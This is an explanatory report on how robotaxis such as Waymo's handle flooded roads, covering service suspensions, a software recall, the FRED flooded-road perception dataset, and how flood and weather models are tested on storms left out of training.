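### Suspending service

On 21 May Waymo announced that it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been closed since April, which made five cities, and AccuWeather later added Nashville to the list. The halt in Atlanta followed a stranding, while the halt in Dallas and Houston was a precaution before forecast storms. On the same day Waymo stopped using freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, but that was because of construction zones, and its cars kept driving on ordinary streets there.

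Smith called the suspension the responsible choice in the short term but argued that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because everyone else has to. The Next Web was harsher, arguing that heavy rain is routine in Atlanta and San Antonio and that a service unable to handle it has not earned the trust its expansion requires. Waymo maintained that its cars can drive in heavy rain and that it stops them only during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible. The criticism and Waymo's account can both be true, since the cars may be able to handle rain but not the water it leaves on the road.

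NHTSA was in contact with Waymo about Atlanta and said it would act if necessary. SFist had reported that the recall followed a federal investigation into flooded streets, but that seems to be a mistake. A Bloomberg article in Transport Topics, written a week after the recall, lists two open NHTSA investigations of Waymo, one into a collision with a child and one into school buses.

### Is there a final remedy?

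Waymo did not resume passenger service in San Antonio until September. Karlis (2026) reported the return on 17 September in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*. Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). According to CultureMap San Antonio, Waymo had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to changing weather and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route.

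These updates go further than the interim remedy because they change what the car does as well as where it may go. It is unclear whether they are the final remedy for the recall. The amended report that NHTSA required in May does not appear to be public, though Waymo may have filed it. Without it, people outside Waymo and NHTSA cannot check whether a car on a fast road will now stop when it detects water it may not be able to cross.

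Even a completed recall would not prove that the problem was fixed. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a 2025 software recall had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

### Stopping in the passable lane

A car that refuses to enter water can also cause trouble. In early May, before the Atlanta storm, a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane of North Lamar Boulevard, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*) that human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through. Cameras in the same city had also recorded Waymos driving onto a flooded street and stalling. The fleet made both mistakes in the same season, which doesn't fit a simple shift by Waymo from overly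 bold cars to overly timid ones.

The problem was much larger in San Francisco on 18 November, when downtown received 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city normally gets in all of November. At about 10:20 a.m., water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes. The woman who filmed it complained that the car was in the shallowest lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* shows another Waymo disabled in floodwater on Bayshore Boulevard.

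At about 11 a.m. Waymo suspended service throughout the Bay Area. A spokesman said the company had tracked the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with emergency managers, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five stranded Waymos. A missing warning could explain what happened in Atlanta, but in San Francisco Waymo had hours of notice and chose to keep part of its fleet running. Nobody outside the company knows how much worse the disruption would have been with the full fleet on the road.

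Stopping is the safer mistake for the people in the car, at least while the water isn't rising. For everyone else, the harm depends on the street. The loss B in the formula above is small when other drivers can easily pass, and large when the car blocks the only lane an ambulance could use. A planner that treats B as fixed will get some of these cases badly wrong. To estimate B, the car must work out which other lanes are still open, using sensors that already work poorly around water.

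Stopped cars also need help from people. One passenger said that his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach customer support, perhaps because too many others were calling. Another passenger's car stopped at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, and remote operators took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. Waymo had the same problem during a power cut in December 2025, when it blamed traffic jams on many cars requesting confirmation at once and overwhelming its human monitors. A flood can also produce many requests at once. For example, ten operators who each need ten minutes per car can help 60 cars an hour, which is plenty on a normal day. If a cloudburst stopped 200 cars together, the last one would wait more than three hours.

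After the December power cut, Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transport agency, said regulators should ask how many autonomous vehicles are reasonable on city streets by time of day, area and weather. If the number of operators is the bottleneck, a practical limit would be the number of cars the operators could clear within an acceptable time if a storm stopped them all.

Five days after the storm, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service ahead of another. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) gives the company's reasons as forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high "king tides" and official safety advice. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that city officials had been discussing the forecast with Waymo for several days, and that the company said staying off the roads would help keep them clear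 for emergency crews. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports that by that Monday forecasters expected less wind and rain than the mayor had first warned of, but still serious coastal flooding. An operator that acts early will sometimes close for a storm that turns out weaker than forecast.

### Tesla and reduced visibility

Tesla's case involves a different failure. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, the software is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This more detailed stage can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding that a defect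 exists.

The Tesla investigation centres on whether the software detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough and warns the driver in time. In San Antonio, the Waymo detected the hazard and drove on, so a better test for blinded cameras would not have stopped it. Nor would more data on how to behave at the edge of a flood help when the sun blinds a camera. Heavy rain at dusk could cause both failures on the same trip, although none of the four crashes that prompted the Tesla investigation involved a flood.

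### Counting incidents without knowing the number of trips

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, has an entry for San Antonio, *Incident 1544* (2026), which consists of a short description, some labels and three news reports. The entry is enough to establish that the failure can happen. Estimating how often it happens would require the number of times a Waymo came to a flooded road, and no public source contains that number. The figure of half a million trips a week can't be used instead, because most of those trips took place on dry streets.

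Even in San Francisco, where at least five cars were stranded, the share stranded is unknown because it is unclear how many were driving. Waymo operates hundreds of cars there and had withdrawn some of them that morning. If 100 were still driving, at least 5% were stranded, and if 400 were, at least 1.25%. The true number stranded is probably higher than five. People film robotaxis because they are conspicuous, but a car that stops on an empty side street at night may never reach the news.

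Near misses appear even less often in the public record. Knudsen's car drove into a flooded road, stood there for several minutes and got out without help. No one was hurt, and the episode became public only because the passenger worked for a newspaper. Other Waymos may have crossed water nearly deep enough to float them. Those trips would be some of the best evidence of how close the system comes to failing, but they are missing from the incident record.

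People also drive into floods. The Atlanta downpour submerged several ordinary cars, and San Francisco firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater within minutes of the trouble on Oak Street. These incidents don't show whether human drivers did better or worse than Waymo, because the mayor counted immobilised robotaxis, while rescue crews count people who needed rescuing. Many human drivers will have stalled and been pushed out by a neighbour without being recorded. Waymo's general safety figures don't allow that comparison either, because so little of the driving behind them took place in floods.

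A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers would include every vehicle that reached the same flooded streets in the same hour of one storm. It would record the water depth, the type of vehicle, and whether the vehicle crossed, turned back, blocked the road or got stuck. Traffic cameras could supply much of this data for human drivers, and Waymo presumably already has it for its robotaxis in the logs of every car that detected potentially untraversable water.

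## Recordings of the same roads dry and flooded

Incident reports rarely include what a car's sensors recorded as it approached the water. Researchers can instead drive a car fitted with sensors along a road during a flood, repeat the drive when the road is dry, and run the same software on both recordings. A team at Queensland University of Technology released *FRED* in May 2026. To the team's knowledge, it is the first driving dataset aimed at water on roads to combine cameras, lidar and positioning.

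### Why water is hard to sense

Water has no fixed appearance for software to learn. *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (Nguyen, Milford and Mahony, 2017) describes the light that reaches a camera from a puddle as a mixture of four parts: reflections of the sky or surroundings, light scattered by the rough surface, light scattered by particles in the water, and light from the ground underneath. The mixture changes with the viewing angle. For calm water and a camera 1.77 m above the road, the height used in that study, the standard formulas for reflection imply that the surface reflects about 6% of the light 3 m ahead, 35% at 10 m and 76% at 40 m. Water close to the car therefore looks mostly like mud or wet asphalt, while water farther away in the same flood looks like sky or trees.

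Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Dry asphalt scatters part of each pulse back to the sensor, but water absorbs most pulses or reflects them away, which leaves a hole in the scan. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (Benham and Mangelson, 2026) explains this effect for boats. Calm water can also act as a mirror. A pulse may bounce off the surface, hit a building and return by the same route. The lidar calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so it places the building below the water. Smooth wet roads can cause the same error. In *All Weather Perception* (2016), such reflections led the software to estimate the ground too low.

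A hole in the scan may indicate water, but dark or absorbent materials also leave holes, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The hole also doesn't show how deep the water is. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) reports that developers routinely exclude flooded roads from the ODD because current perception software cannot estimate depth.

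### Why the road has to be the same

Suppose a method for locating a car scores 95% on a dry suburban street and 70% on a flooded country road. The water may have caused the difference, or the country road may simply have fewer buildings to recognise. As a rough model, let the score be a + b + e, where a depends on the road, b on whether it is flooded, and e on everything else, such as the light, the season and the parked cars. If the researchers use the same road for both recordings, a cancels out, and the loss is

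(b_dry − b_flooded) + (e_dry − e_flooded).

Dry and flooded recordings of the same road can also differ for reasons other than the water, because they were made on different days. A second dry recording, made on another day, would show how large these differences usually are. Testers on a closed course can avoid most of them by adding the water themselves.

*Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same trade-off for driving data in general. A team that drives many roads once each can't separate the effect of the road from that of the conditions, but if it drives one road many times, developers may build software that works only there. Lisus and colleagues drove nine routes about six times each, some of them in snow or dust, and found that many leading methods for tracking a car's position did much worse on the harder routes than on simple ones.

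### Nine minutes of driving around Brisbane

The Queensland team used a Renault Zoe equipped for automated driving. The car had front and rear cameras, a 64-beam lidar on the roof that scanned in all directions, a motion sensor, and satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. *FRED* contains about 5,340 samples, each with two images, a lidar scan and position data. At roughly ten samples a second, that is about nine minutes of driving.

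Of the five locations, Mount Cotton has puddles, Pullenvale has a running stream, and Cambogan, Dairy Creek and Holmview have more serious flooding. The dry runs continue through the spots that had been flooded. The team has no dry run for Mount Cotton, so there are four pairs of dry and flooded recordings.

It is unclear how much time passed between the flooded and dry recordings of each road. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) write in *Flooded Road Environments Dataset (FRED)* that they returned for the dry runs months later, and that the date in each file name is the date of recording. But the flooded run at Cambogan is dated 11 August 2025 and the dry run 12 August. At Pullenvale, the flooded run is dated five weeks after the dry one. If the file names are right, the Cambogan pair is a cleaner comparison than the written account suggests, because little besides the water had time to change.

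For the flooded runs, the team labelled every pixel of the front camera's images as water hazard, road or other. Software copied the labels from frame to frame, and people checked and corrected them. The labels mark where the water is but not how deep it is, so researchers can't use them to test whether software correctly judges if a road is passable. They still fill the gap left by Puddle-1000, a widely used earlier collection of 985 labelled images that went offline when its storage service closed.

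### Finding the water

The team scored water detectors by intersection over union (IoU). Let P be the set of pixels that the detector marks as water and G the set that really is water. Then

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|,

the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a flood covers 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 800, of which 600 are water, the IoU is 600/1,200, or 50%.

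Plain accuracy, the share of all pixels labelled correctly, greatly overstates how well a system detects water because most of an image isn't water. Nguyen and colleagues put polarising filters on two cameras, since water polarises the light it reflects. On a country road, the best version of their system labelled 97% of pixels correctly, but only 38% of the pixels it marked as water were water, partly because wet ground also polarises light. Their figures imply an IoU of about 36%.

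The Queensland team tested five detectors. The table gives the average IoU per image, in percent.

| Detector | Trained on | Mount Cotton | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Pullenvale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with reflection unit | Flooded Mount Cotton run | 86.88 | 31.06 | 6.93 | 18.82 | 17.99 |
| V-Flood | Urban flood video | 30.31 | 19.37 | 43.42 | 19.77 | 19.53 |
| YOLOv8 | Other images of water | 19.22 | 12.35 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 24.88 |
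| GA-Nav (RUGD) | Off-road terrain | 21.78 | 13.59 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 20.83 |
| GA-Nav (RELLIS-3D) | Off-road terrain | 23.0 | 0.56 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 7.62 |

The first detector is a standard image-labelling network with an added unit that directs it towards reflections. It is the only detector trained on these recordings, and its score of 86.88 comes from the same Mount Cotton run it was trained on. That score shows that the network could fit those images, but it is weak evidence of how well the network would find the same puddles on another day. The fall to an average of 18.7 at the other four sites therefore exaggerates how much performance drops in a new place. It also reflects a change from puddles to floods. The team could have begun to separate these effects by holding back part of the Mount Cotton run for testing and training a second copy of the network on one of the larger floods.

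V-Flood, which was not trained on images from any of the sites, averaged 25.5 at those four, ahead of the network trained at Mount Cotton. Without Dairy Creek, the Mount Cotton network is slightly ahead. Four sites are too few to show whether the right kind of flood matters more in training than the right car and camera.

The averaging rule makes the low scores harder to interpret. When an image contains no water and the detector marks none, the IoU is 0/0, and the team counts it as 100%. This is reasonable, because a car should get credit for recognising a dry road. But a detector that never marked any water would score 25% at a site where a quarter of the images had none. *FRED* doesn't report the share of images without water, so some of the scores in the table may come largely from those images. The rule can also penalise small errors too heavily, because a single wrongly marked pixel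 on a dry road lowers the score for that image from 100% to zero. Reporting separate scores for images with and without water would solve both problems.

All the detectors had trouble with distant water. At Cambogan, the network trained at Mount Cotton marked the flood fairly well at close range but missed most of it at a moderate distance. This may be partly because water that looks muddy up close looks like a mirror from farther away, and a distant flood also fills fewer pixels. The distance matters because a car at 40 mph that brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 40 m to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. Polarising filters might help, because polarisation is a strong signal at shallow viewing angles. Nguyen and colleagues used it to detect water more than 100 m away, although they took their training and test images from the same drives.

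False alarms often occurred where shadows fell across the road or its surface was uneven. A developer who raises the detection threshold to prevent needless braking will miss more real water. The team tested its own network only on flooded runs. Testing it on the dry runs would have made false alarms easy to count, because any water detected there would be a mistake.

The team tested only published, camera-based methods, not commercial systems or detectors that used the lidar. Waymo says its car in San Antonio detected the water and kept going, so a low IoU here doesn't measure how often a robotaxi overlooks a flood. Because a person drove the Zoe, the recordings also can't show what planning software would have done when the car reached the water.

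### Recognising a flooded place

Visual place recognition estimates a car's position by finding the most similar image in a stored collection of images with known locations. Software turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the stored image with the closest list. Recall@1 is the share of new images for which the chosen image shows the right place. The team counted a match as right if the stored image was taken within 10 m of the new one, and left out any new image that had no stored image that close.

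The stored collection combined one dry run from each of the four paired sites. All eight methods scored 100% on a second set of dry runs. On the flooded runs, they lost between 4.8 points (BoQ) and 18.2 points (CricaVPR), averaged over the sites. The loss varied as much between sites as between methods. Averaged over the eight methods, it was 16.8 points at Cambogan, 10.9 at Dairy Creek, 3.3 at Holmview and 0.8 at Pullenvale. The team attributes the small loss at Pullenvale to the stream covering less of the road and so changing the images less.

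The perfect dry scores are weaker evidence than they look. The team recorded the stored images and the dry test images on the same day, only two to eight minutes apart according to the times in the file names, so the clouds, shadows and parked cars would hardly have changed. The team suggests that the same-day recording and the short runs, about 30 seconds each, explain the 100%. The flooded runs took place on other days, so part of the drop in scores may not be due to the water.

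The Pullenvale results partly answer this objection. The dry and flooded runs there were also at least five weeks apart, on either account of the dates, and the methods still averaged 99.2%. A change of day without much water barely reduced their performance, so water is the likelier cause of the large loss at Cambogan. But Pullenvale is only one site, and a dry run at Cambogan from another week would be a much better control.

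The test was also easy in other respects. The software had to tell apart places on only four short stretches of road, whereas a city has thousands of streets, many of them alike. The driver avoided dangerous water on the flooded runs, so the scores don't cover a car with only water in view of its cameras. But a robotaxi doesn't rely on matching photographs alone, and one with good satellite positioning could still locate itself after a 17-point drop in recall@1. The drop matters most where the satellite signal is poor, such as between tall buildings or in underpasses, which also collect water.

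### Does training on rain, snow and fog help?

Researchers have far more data on other bad weather than on floods. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes ACDC, which has about 1,000 images each of fog, rain, snow and night on Swiss roads. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses recordings of fog, rain, snow and difficult lighting on four types of route. *FogDrive* (2026) has 132,996 simulated frames, about 25 times as many samples as the Brisbane recordings, and shows its scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog. None of the three datasets has a category for floods.

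Training in one kind of weather carries over only partly to another. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, trained a separate copy of a network on each of the four ACDC conditions and tested every copy on all four. The copy trained on rain had an average IoU of 68.4% in rain, 54.2% in snow, 53.3% in fog and 42.8% at night. Networks trained on all four conditions together did better than the copies trained on one. New images can lower scores even when the kinds of weather stay the same. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, report that a large network scored 16.1 points lower on the test images than on the validation images in a 2026 contest that covered blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare. They reduced the gap to 6.5 points with a smaller network and more careful training. A lower score at a new flood site may therefore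 be due mostly to the change of images rather than to the flooding.

For fog, training on paired images has worked very well. Dense simulated fog cost one standard network 14.9 points. After Leta and colleagues added a second branch and trained it on matching clear and foggy images, the loss was 2.5 points. It would be natural to try the same with dry and flooded images, but the method depends on an assumption that floods break. Leta and colleagues want

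f(D(J)) ≈ f(J),

where J is the clear image, D is the effect of the weather on it and f is the network's labelling. In other words, the labels should stay the same whatever the weather. That's right for fog, because a road in fog is still a road. In a flood the correct label changes, and a network trained to label the flooded street exactly like the dry one would learn to call the water "road".

The available labels don't cover flooding either. ACDC uses 19 classes, including road, terrain and sky, but none for water, so a network could label every test image correctly and still have no way to mark a flood.

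Training on rain and fog probably helps a car recognise vehicles, people and signs during a storm. None of these studies tested a network on flooded roads, so it is unknown whether such training also helps a car find the water, and the labels are a reason to doubt that it does. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training two copies of a water detector on labelled floods, adding rain and fog images to the training of one, and comparing them at flood sites absent from both training sets.

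Training on more varied floods looks more promising. In *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that combines vision and language on 1,600 images from sources including street cameras, drones and dashcams. The model uses objects of known size, such as a half-covered wheel, to assign each image to one of four levels: no floodwater, under 15 cm, 15 to 30 cm, or over 30 cm. It graded 92% of 200 similar images correctly, and its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points on 1,000 street-camera images from Tianjin, a city it had not been trained on. Conventional image classifiers scored 4 points lower than the model on the first set and 13.6 points lower on the Tianjin images, so the model's method seems to have mattered as well as the variety of its training data.

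Grading a whole picture is easier than outlining the water in it, so these percentages aren't comparable with the IoU scores from Brisbane. The Tianjin cameras were also fixed to the street, while a car's camera is low and moving. Each of the four levels made up a quarter of the test images, so a larger share of warnings would be false on an ordinary day. The correct answers were also judgements from photographs. The two people who labelled the images disagreed mostly about whether water was above or below 30 cm, the Australian still-water limit for a small car.

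## Flood and weather models tested on storms left out of training

A vehicle's cameras show only the water in front of it. Planning a route across a city also requires knowing which other roads are flooded or soon will be. A flood model estimates the depth of water on each road from rainfall, tides and terrain. Predicting floods further ahead also requires a forecast from a weather model. Developers test both kinds of model on past weather, and the scores depend heavily on which part of the record they keep out of training.

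### Four ways to split the record

In a random split, developers train the model on randomly chosen hours and test it on the rest. In a date split, they train on everything before a cut-off and test on what came later. In a withheld-storm test, they put all the hours of a storm in either the training data or the test data. In a severity split, developers train on ordinary events and test on every event above a certain size.

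In an invented example, an underpass flooded in four storms. In date order, the water was 70, 10, 40 and 20 cm deep, give or take a centimetre from hour to hour. Rainfall over the previous three days was 90, 20, 60 and 35 mm, and hardly changed during each storm. The "model" has no information about drains or slopes. It finds the training hour with the closest three-day rainfall and copies its depth.

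| Split | Trained on | Tested on | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hours | Half the hours of every storm | The other half | About 1 cm |
| Later dates | The first three storms | The last storm (20 cm) | 10 cm |
| Whole storms | Three storms at a time | Each storm in turn | 17.5 cm |
| Severity | The three smaller storms | The 70 cm storm | 30 cm |

With a random split, the rainfall total identifies the storm, and the model copies the answer from another hour of the same storm in the training data. An error of 1 cm is therefore almost no evidence of how accurate the model will be on the next storm. The date split is closer to real use, but its result depends on which storms came last. Here the worst storm came first, which made the test easy. Only the severity split guarantees a test on a flood larger than any in the training data.

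### Dallas: 15 storms for training, five for testing

*Predicting real-time roadway pluvial flood risk* (Safaei-Moghadam, Hosseinzadeh and Minsker, 2024) trained models on 15 storms and tested them on five others. The models predicted, in 12-minute steps, whether drivers would report flooding on the navigation app Waze at 15 flood-prone intersections in Dallas.

The researchers set each model's warning threshold to catch about 90% of the reported floods in the training storms. In the test storms, the best model by this measure, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), caught 73%, but only 25% of its warnings matched a report. Another model, XGBoost, did better on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms across all thresholds. Its score fell from 0.68 in training to 0.40 in testing. Random guessing would score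 about 0.09, so the model had learned something useful, but much less than its training score suggests.

The storms may not have been fully separate. One began on the afternoon of 8 October 2018 and lasted ten hours, and another began eight hours after it ended. The published list doesn't show which five storms were used for testing. If one of these two was used for training and the other for testing, the test was a little easier than it looks.

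### Norfolk: a model of another model

Zahura and Goodall (2022), in *Predicting combined tidal and pluvial flood inundation*, modeled flooding on 16,914 road segments in Norfolk, Virginia, each 50 m long. They had no measured depths for that many streets, so they used hourly depths simulated by TUFLOW, a physics-based model that takes hours to run. They trained a random forest to reproduce those depths in seconds, and tested it on four days of heavy rain and two of high tide that were not in its training data.

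The researchers focused on road segments under at least 30 cm of water, which they treated as impassable. Trained only on rainstorms, the random forest found 80% and 85% of these segments on two of the rainy days, but only 50% and 61% on the other two. On the tidal days it found 56% and 61%, and roughly half of the segments it flagged were false alarms. Adding eight tidal events to the training data raised the detection rates on the tidal days to 78% and 71% and greatly reduced the false alarms, while the rain results changed little. Tide height had been an input from the start, but the first version had no examples of tidal floods to learn from.

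One of the tidal test days, 9 September 2018, was the day before a training day, so part of its improvement may come from overlap between the two. The other test day was not next to a training day and still improved by ten points.

Zahura and Goodall chose test days for which they had Waze reports, which began only in August 2017. The two wettest days, with 189 and 177 mm of rain, were in 2016 and went into the training data. The wettest test day had 94 mm, so the results don't show how the model would handle a record storm. The researchers also left out underpasses because they had no information on the pumps that drain them, although underpasses are among the places where flood warnings matter most for route planning.

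In a follow-up study, *A comparison of machine learning surrogate models of street-scale flooding in Norfolk*, McSpadden, Roy and colleagues (2023) put "truth" in quotation marks when describing TUFLOW's output. A model that matches a simulation perfectly also repeats its mistakes. They also found that heavier rain tended to coincide with slightly higher tides in the training storms (a correlation of 0.15) but slightly lower tides in the test storms (−0.14). With so few storms, such a difference can easily arise by chance.

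### Houston: three storms in date order

OpenSafe Mobility, a system from Rice University, uses a physics-based flood model. Panakkal and colleagues first adjusted the model to match the Tax Day flood of April 2016 and tested it on Hurricane Harvey in 2017. They then readjusted the model using both storms and tested the system on the tropical storms Imelda (2019) and Beta (2020). These tests combine a date split with a withheld-storm test. The Harvey test also resembles a severity split, because Harvey brought record rainfall.

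They scored water levels at three river gauges by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

E = 1 − Σ(o − m)² / Σ(o − ō)²,

where o is the observed level, m the modelled level and ō the average observed level. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. The scores were 0.88 to 0.93 for Harvey, 0.60 to 0.70 for Imelda and 0.53 to 0.89 for Beta.

The most extreme storm had the best scores, partly because the flood model leaves out storm drains and pumps, which make less difference once a huge storm has overwhelmed them. The scoring formula also favours large storms, because an error of 30 cm affects the score less when the river has risen eight metres than when it has risen two.

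Depths on roads were harder to estimate. The average error was 48 cm across ten traffic-camera observations during Harvey. In the smaller storms, the model overestimated the water on parts of two highways, again because it left out the drainage. The researchers note that such places are predictable from the terrain, so a planner could treat the model's estimates there with more caution.

The models for all three cities used rain that gauges or radar had already measured. Planning for the next hour requires forecast rain, which adds another source of error. McSpadden and colleagues ran their models with and without one input, the heaviest 15 minutes of rain in each hour, because they could not find a suitable forecast of it.

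### When nobody reports the flood

A Waze report is evidence that a road flooded, but a flooded road may go unreported because nobody drove past. In Dallas, the false alarms that followed 30 to 40 mm of rain in two hours all occurred between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when few drivers were out, so some of them were probably real floods.

This affects precision, the share of warnings that are correct. Suppose that drivers report a fraction r of the floods that the model catches, and never report a dry road. Then

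true precision = measured precision / r.

If drivers report half of those floods, the random forest's true precision is 50%, not 25%. Nobody knows the reporting rate r, and it surely varies by road and time of day.

Missing reports also distort training. Two of the three Dallas models relied heavily on whether it was afternoon, when Waze users seem most likely to post. A model trained this way partly learns when people report floods, so it may underestimate the danger to an ambulance at 3 a.m. Setting the time input to "afternoon" for every prediction could correct this by making the model estimate what drivers would report if they were there.

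Checks that count only reported floods have the opposite weakness. They don't penalise false alarms, so a model that predicted flooding across the entire city would score 100%. In Norfolk, TUFLOW showed more than 10 cm of water near 87.5% of Waze reports, and the random forest trained to copy it did so near 90.4%. The higher score doesn't mean the random forest is better, because on the wettest test day it predicted flooding on about a quarter more segments than TUFLOW did, which makes hits easier. In Houston, OpenSafe Mobility showed flooding within 50 m of at least 80% of residents' reports in each storm. Within 5 m, the figure was about 20%, but the city often recorded reports at a nearby address instead of at the flooded spot.

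Other records have different gaps. Houston's traffic cameras show when a road was flooded, but someone has to judge the depth by eye. High-water marks show the greatest depth but not when the water reached it. Official closures can cover much more road than the water does. During Harvey, the state listed the whole Interstate 610 loop as closed because of flooding, although only parts of it were under water. To find out how often a model wrongly marks roads as closed, testers need a sample of roads that someone checked whether or not anyone had complained of flooding there.

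### Rivers without their extreme years

A good score on withheld storms does not show how a machine-learning model will perform in a storm worse than any in its training data. Two experiments tested this by removing the most extreme events from training, with apparently opposite results.

In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues predicted daily flow in 498 US river basins. For each river, they trained their models only on years in which the highest flow had a return period of five years or less, and tested them on years with larger floods. They also removed the year before each test year from training, because the models took in 365 days of weather at a time.

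Their main model was an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from one day to the next. They compared it with a version that must account for all the water entering a basin, and with SAC-SMA, a simpler conventional model fitted to the same years. A fourth model, the physics-based US National Water Model, had an advantage because its developers had not excluded extreme years. The table gives the median results for the date split and the severity split. The bias is the error in the highest 2% of flows, and a negative number means the model predicted too little water.

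| Model | Efficiency, later dates | Efficiency, extreme years | Bias, later dates | Bias, extreme years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| LSTM that conserves water | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| SAC-SMA | 0.63 | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

Efficiency rose in the extreme years for every model, but Frame and colleagues attribute this to the larger swings in flow, as with Harvey. Bias is more informative, and all four models underestimated high flows by more in the extreme years. The National Water Model was the same in both tests, so the increase of about seven points in its underestimation reflects harder test years rather than missing training data. The LSTM's underestimation grew by about ten points. By this rough comparison, removing the extreme years from its training data added only about three points.

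The LSTM also predicted flood peaks better than the other models in most groups, but the National Water Model was slightly better for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years. Forcing the network to conserve water made its predictions worse, although the researchers had expected this constraint to help with unprecedented rain.

### Weather without its strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, found a much clearer failure. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. Sun and colleagues trained five versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather from 1979 to 2015. The training data for one version excluded all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the strongest classes, anywhere in the world. They tested the versions on 20 Category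 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. Yet all versions had similar accuracy for global weather, according to the study's 2024 preprint, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem.

By contrast, model versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin could still forecast Category 5 cyclones in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

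That result helps to reconcile the two experiments. A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker events in the same place, from translocation, in which it learns from equally strong or stronger events elsewhere. Frame and colleagues set the severity limit separately for each river but trained on all the rivers together. A flow that was extreme for a dry basin may have been ordinary in a wet one, so the LSTM could have learned about such flows from other rivers. Their test is therefore more like removing cyclones from one ocean than from the whole world.

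The models also had different tasks. The LSTM had to turn measured rainfall into river flow, while FourCastNet had to produce the storm itself. The gap between training and testing was wider for the cyclones, because the strongest ones left in training were Category 2. Removing every year in which flow exceeded a fixed value per square kilometre, using the same value for all rivers, would show how much the LSTM depended on what it learned from other rivers.

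### Dubai's rain and other follow-ups

Sun and colleagues' 2026 paper examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Averaged over a 100 km square, the heaviest 12-hour rainfall was 60 mm, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data of three AI weather models, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted peaks of more than 50 mm. FuXi got the timing and place about right but predicted less than 33 mm.

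The training data contained storms of the same kind elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. Additional training experiments and an analysis of which regions influenced the forecasts supported translocation, meaning that the models applied what they had learned from storms in other places. The researchers found no evidence of extrapolation. Because of the cost, they did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which would have been the cleanest test.

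Newer cyclone models have made progress. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested several on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. An AI model called FGN predicted location better than the leading European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that were scored, but it still underestimated peak winds. The scoring left out 12 other storms from 2025 because at least one system did not produce a recognisable cyclone in enough of its forecasts, so the results may omit some of the worst failures.

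*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model trained on global weather data and a database of past cyclones. For cyclones from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later. AI models in general can therefore forecast strong winds. But both studies tested on later dates without removing the strongest storms from training, so neither contradicts the failure of FourCastNet. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that physics-based models still performed better in record-breaking weather.

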